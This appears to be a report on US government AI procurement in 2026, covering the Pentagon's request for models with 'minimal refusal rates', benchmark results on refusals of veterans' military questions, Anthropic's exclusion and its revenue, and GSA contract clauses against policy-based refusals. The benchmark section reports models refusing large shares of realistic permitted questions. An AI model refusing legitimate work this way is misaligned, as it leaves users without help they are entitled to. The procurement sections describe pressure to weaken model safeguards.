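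### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published the best evidence that the Pentagon wanted custom models. It had obtained an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, labeled P00003, through a public records lawsuit. The agreement required OpenAI to deliver, among other items, "OpenAI Mission Models," defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates." A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

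OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft, but that OpenAI had rejected it and the final agreement did not contain it.

The government's account changed twice. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

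A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, then said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase on February 6 and dropped it from the version they signed on February 27. The later version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the section's entire text. An agency can easily release the wrong draft, so OpenAI's account is plausible, and the signed February 6 text would show whether it is correct.

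In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the wording. It did so at least three weeks before Hegseth excluded Anthropic, so the exclusion did not prompt the request, although his January memorandum may have.

It is less clear what the Pentagon meant by the phrase. Khlaaf thought it probably referred to "little or no safeguards." It could also describe a model that rarely refuses when an analyst needs a terrorist manual summarized, which an intelligence agency could reasonably want. Even Anthropic, the supplier with the strictest contract terms, was already providing government customers with a similar, more permissive model, Claude Gov, before the dispute.

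### How often the models refuse

Tests can show how a model behaves, which contracts can't. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers searched each response for phrases such as "I can't," then used another model to check whether it was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

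The table gives results for some of the four companies' models. Most of the remaining responses were evasive or blank.

| Public model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |

By this measure, the Pentagon excluded the maker of one of the less reluctant models and signed with the maker of the most reluctant one in the table. That model's reluctance may be why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for fewer refusals. A supplier's contract terms also reveal little about its model, since Anthropic wouldn't sign, yet the public version of Claude would have been more likely than GPT 5.2 to answer a soldier's awkward question.

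The percentages are somewhat suspect because the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unusable, and because they deliberately collected questions that models were likely to refuse. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test that includes questions about when troops may use force and how they should treat detainees, refusal rates were below 2% for every model. The paper adds that even rare refusals can matter because they tend to fall on questions with serious consequences.

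Settings also affect how often a model answers. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on, a larger gap than between most companies. Measuring change over time would therefore require keeping both the questions and the settings the same.

The companies had trained these models before Hegseth excluded Anthropic, so the results are a baseline. Running the 221 questions on the public models of late 2026 would show whether public models have become more permissive. The same test could show how permissive the military versions are, but only the Pentagon and its suppliers have access to them.

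A little evidence suggests that OpenAI's military work has not loosened the limits on its consumer product. When The Intercept reported on the contract in September, the ordinary version of ChatGPT still refused to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, though a single request proves very little. Anthropic also keeps separate models and policies for national security customers, and a developer that can sell two versions has less reason to weaken the one that schools and banks use.

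Maintaining two versions costs money, however, which gives a supplier a reason to offer only one. A government office may also end up with the public version, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did, and ask the supplier to relax the limits. But the supplier can do that for one customer without changing the limits for everyone else.

### Contract money and the cost of exclusion

The Pentagon's contract was small compared with the rest of Anthropic's business, but the exclusion put far more at risk than the contract was worth. The run rate in the table is recent revenue projected over a full year.

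| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that the July 2025 Pentagon agreement could pay | $200 million over two years |
| What Anthropic feared the full measures could cost it in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" |
| Business customers that contacted Anthropic with concerns | More than 100 |
| Anthropic's run rate | Over $9 billion in January 2026, $47 billion in May, over $65 billion by August |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $4.73 billion in the first quarter, over $11.5 billion in the second |
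| Anthropic's valuation | $380 billion in February, $965 billion in May |

The first three figures come from the California court's order. Fortune (2026) reported the February valuation two weeks before the exclusion, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the later valuation and the January run rate. The May run rate is from Fortune (2026). The August run rate and the quarterly revenue are from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which relayed preliminary figures from Bloomberg.

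The agreement's money gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. Spread over two years, it could have come to at most $100 million a year, or about 1% of the company's January revenue run rate. By the second quarter, Anthropic was taking in $200 million, the agreement's maximum total, in less than two days.

The exclusion was a much stronger threat. If "multiple billions" means at least two, the exclusion put at risk at least 20 times what the agreement could have paid in a year. The leverage came mostly from what other customers might do. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic of their "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

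Anthropic's later growth doesn't show that exclusion is harmless, because Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month and the company might have grown faster without the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth slowed in the third quarter, but growth that fast was likely to slow eventually, even without the dispute.

In a prospectus published in October before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. But companies use a prospectus to list nearly everything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how much damage the dispute has done.

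For a smaller company, such as a startup with $50 million in annual revenue, an extra $100 million a year would triple revenue, and its managers might give up a usage restriction without anyone threatening them. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because it had so many customers outside defense. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a supplier that depends on military contracts would behave.

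### Whether the exclusion deterred other suppliers

Google accepted loose terms in April, and the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May. These deals are consistent with the companies having been deterred from seeking strict limits, but also with their never having wanted them. Google had dropped its old pledges a year earlier, and Hegseth had required the standard clause since January.

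OpenAI's behavior counts against a strong version of the deterrence argument. Days after the exclusion, it asked the Pentagon for tighter wording on surveillance and got it. The Pentagon had just lost its main supplier on classified networks, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to ask.

Suppliers may have learned to seek limits differently. OpenAI described its limits largely in terms of existing law, relied on software for much of the protection, and avoided attacking the Pentagon in public. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that went beyond the law and defended them openly. A company that watched both negotiations would have good reason to copy OpenAI. If companies did so, suppliers would still limit military use, but fewer of their limits would forbid anything the law allows.

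Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warning gives competitors another reason to be careful, but showing that it changed their behavior would require internal messages or contract drafts from before and after February 27. The P00003 episode suggests that public records lawsuits may eventually uncover some.

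### Forces in the other direction

Public criticism made at least one developer, OpenAI, more cautious. Altman went back to the Pentagon to rework the company's surveillance terms. OpenAI has a very large consumer business, and users who dislike a military deal can easily switch to another chatbot. Fear of losing them may have been one of Altman's reasons, although legal critics and AI workers were also pressuring him.

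Employees have had less visible success. Google workers signed the February letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but Google still signed its classified agreement in April. The company did leave the drone swarm competition after an internal ethics review, so internal checks can restrain it. These checks seem to work better on what Google builds than on what it lets the Pentagon do with a product it already sells.

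Some investors contacted Anthropic with concerns in March, but by the end of May investors had put in another $65 billion at more than twice the February valuation. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. With that much cash, Anthropic can keep an unpopular restriction for a long time.

Selling shares to the public could weaken this support if new shareholders want the government's business back. They would have trouble forcing the company to pursue it, because Anthropic's founders keep control through a special class of shares. But Mowshowitz also complains that the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to give up for safety, perhaps to make it look like a normal business. If he is right, wanting to attract investors is already affecting how Anthropic talks about caution.

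The government's own demand for Anthropic's technology also weakened the pressure on the company. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA were reportedly adopting Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Anthropic contributed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. In June Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had thrown the company out "forever," but the threat was weaker because the NSA and other parts of the government were asking for its next model.

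None of this shows that caution is reliably rewarded. Agencies wanted Mythos because it was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's models had been mediocre, investors and officials would probably have been far less patient with its two prohibitions.

### The clause in civilian contracts

The all-lawful-uses clause came close to spreading across the civilian government. On March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) issued a draft clause for AI contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Much of the government buys through GSA programs, so the agency's standard terms matter to nearly every large software supplier.

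GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required the supplier to grant an irrevocable license to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies." This explicitly did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers learned in training.

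The draft would have done more damage to the filters that OpenAI relies on than to trained refusals. Suppose a civilian agency asks a model to rank benefit claimants by how likely they are to commit fraud, and the supplier's usage policy forbids scoring people this way. Under the draft, the supplier could no longer rely on its policy and would probably have to switch off any filter that enforced it, but a model trained to decline such requests could presumably go on declining them. An agency and a supplier could still have agreed on different license terms for a particular order.

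Suppliers and advocates objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson's group, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposal in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). In June GSA published a revision for further comment. It replaced the broad license with one limited to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but wanted changes to other parts of the clause.

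GSA issued the final version of the clause in the fall, for use from October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists many changes since June, but not the return of the lawful-purpose license. The clause does override any supplier policy that conflicts with it, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The effect on a supplier's limits depends on the license. A policy against scoring claimants conflicts with a right to use the model for anything lawful, but not necessarily with a right to use it for translating documents.

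The final clause also gives suppliers a modest reason to be careful. They must tell the government within seven days of a material change that substantially reduces a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. This is only a duty to report, and the March draft contained a similar one alongside its rule against refusals. But an agency that learns of a weakened safeguard can complain, and the final clause lets it suspend its use of the model at any time.

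Hegseth imposed the Pentagon's purchasing clause by memorandum, and suppliers faced it one at a time in confidential negotiations. GSA asked for public comments on its purchasing rule. It dropped the broad license after the first round of objections, then received more than 75 comments on its revised draft over the summer. Suppliers may have found it easier to resist when they could object together without risking their own contracts.
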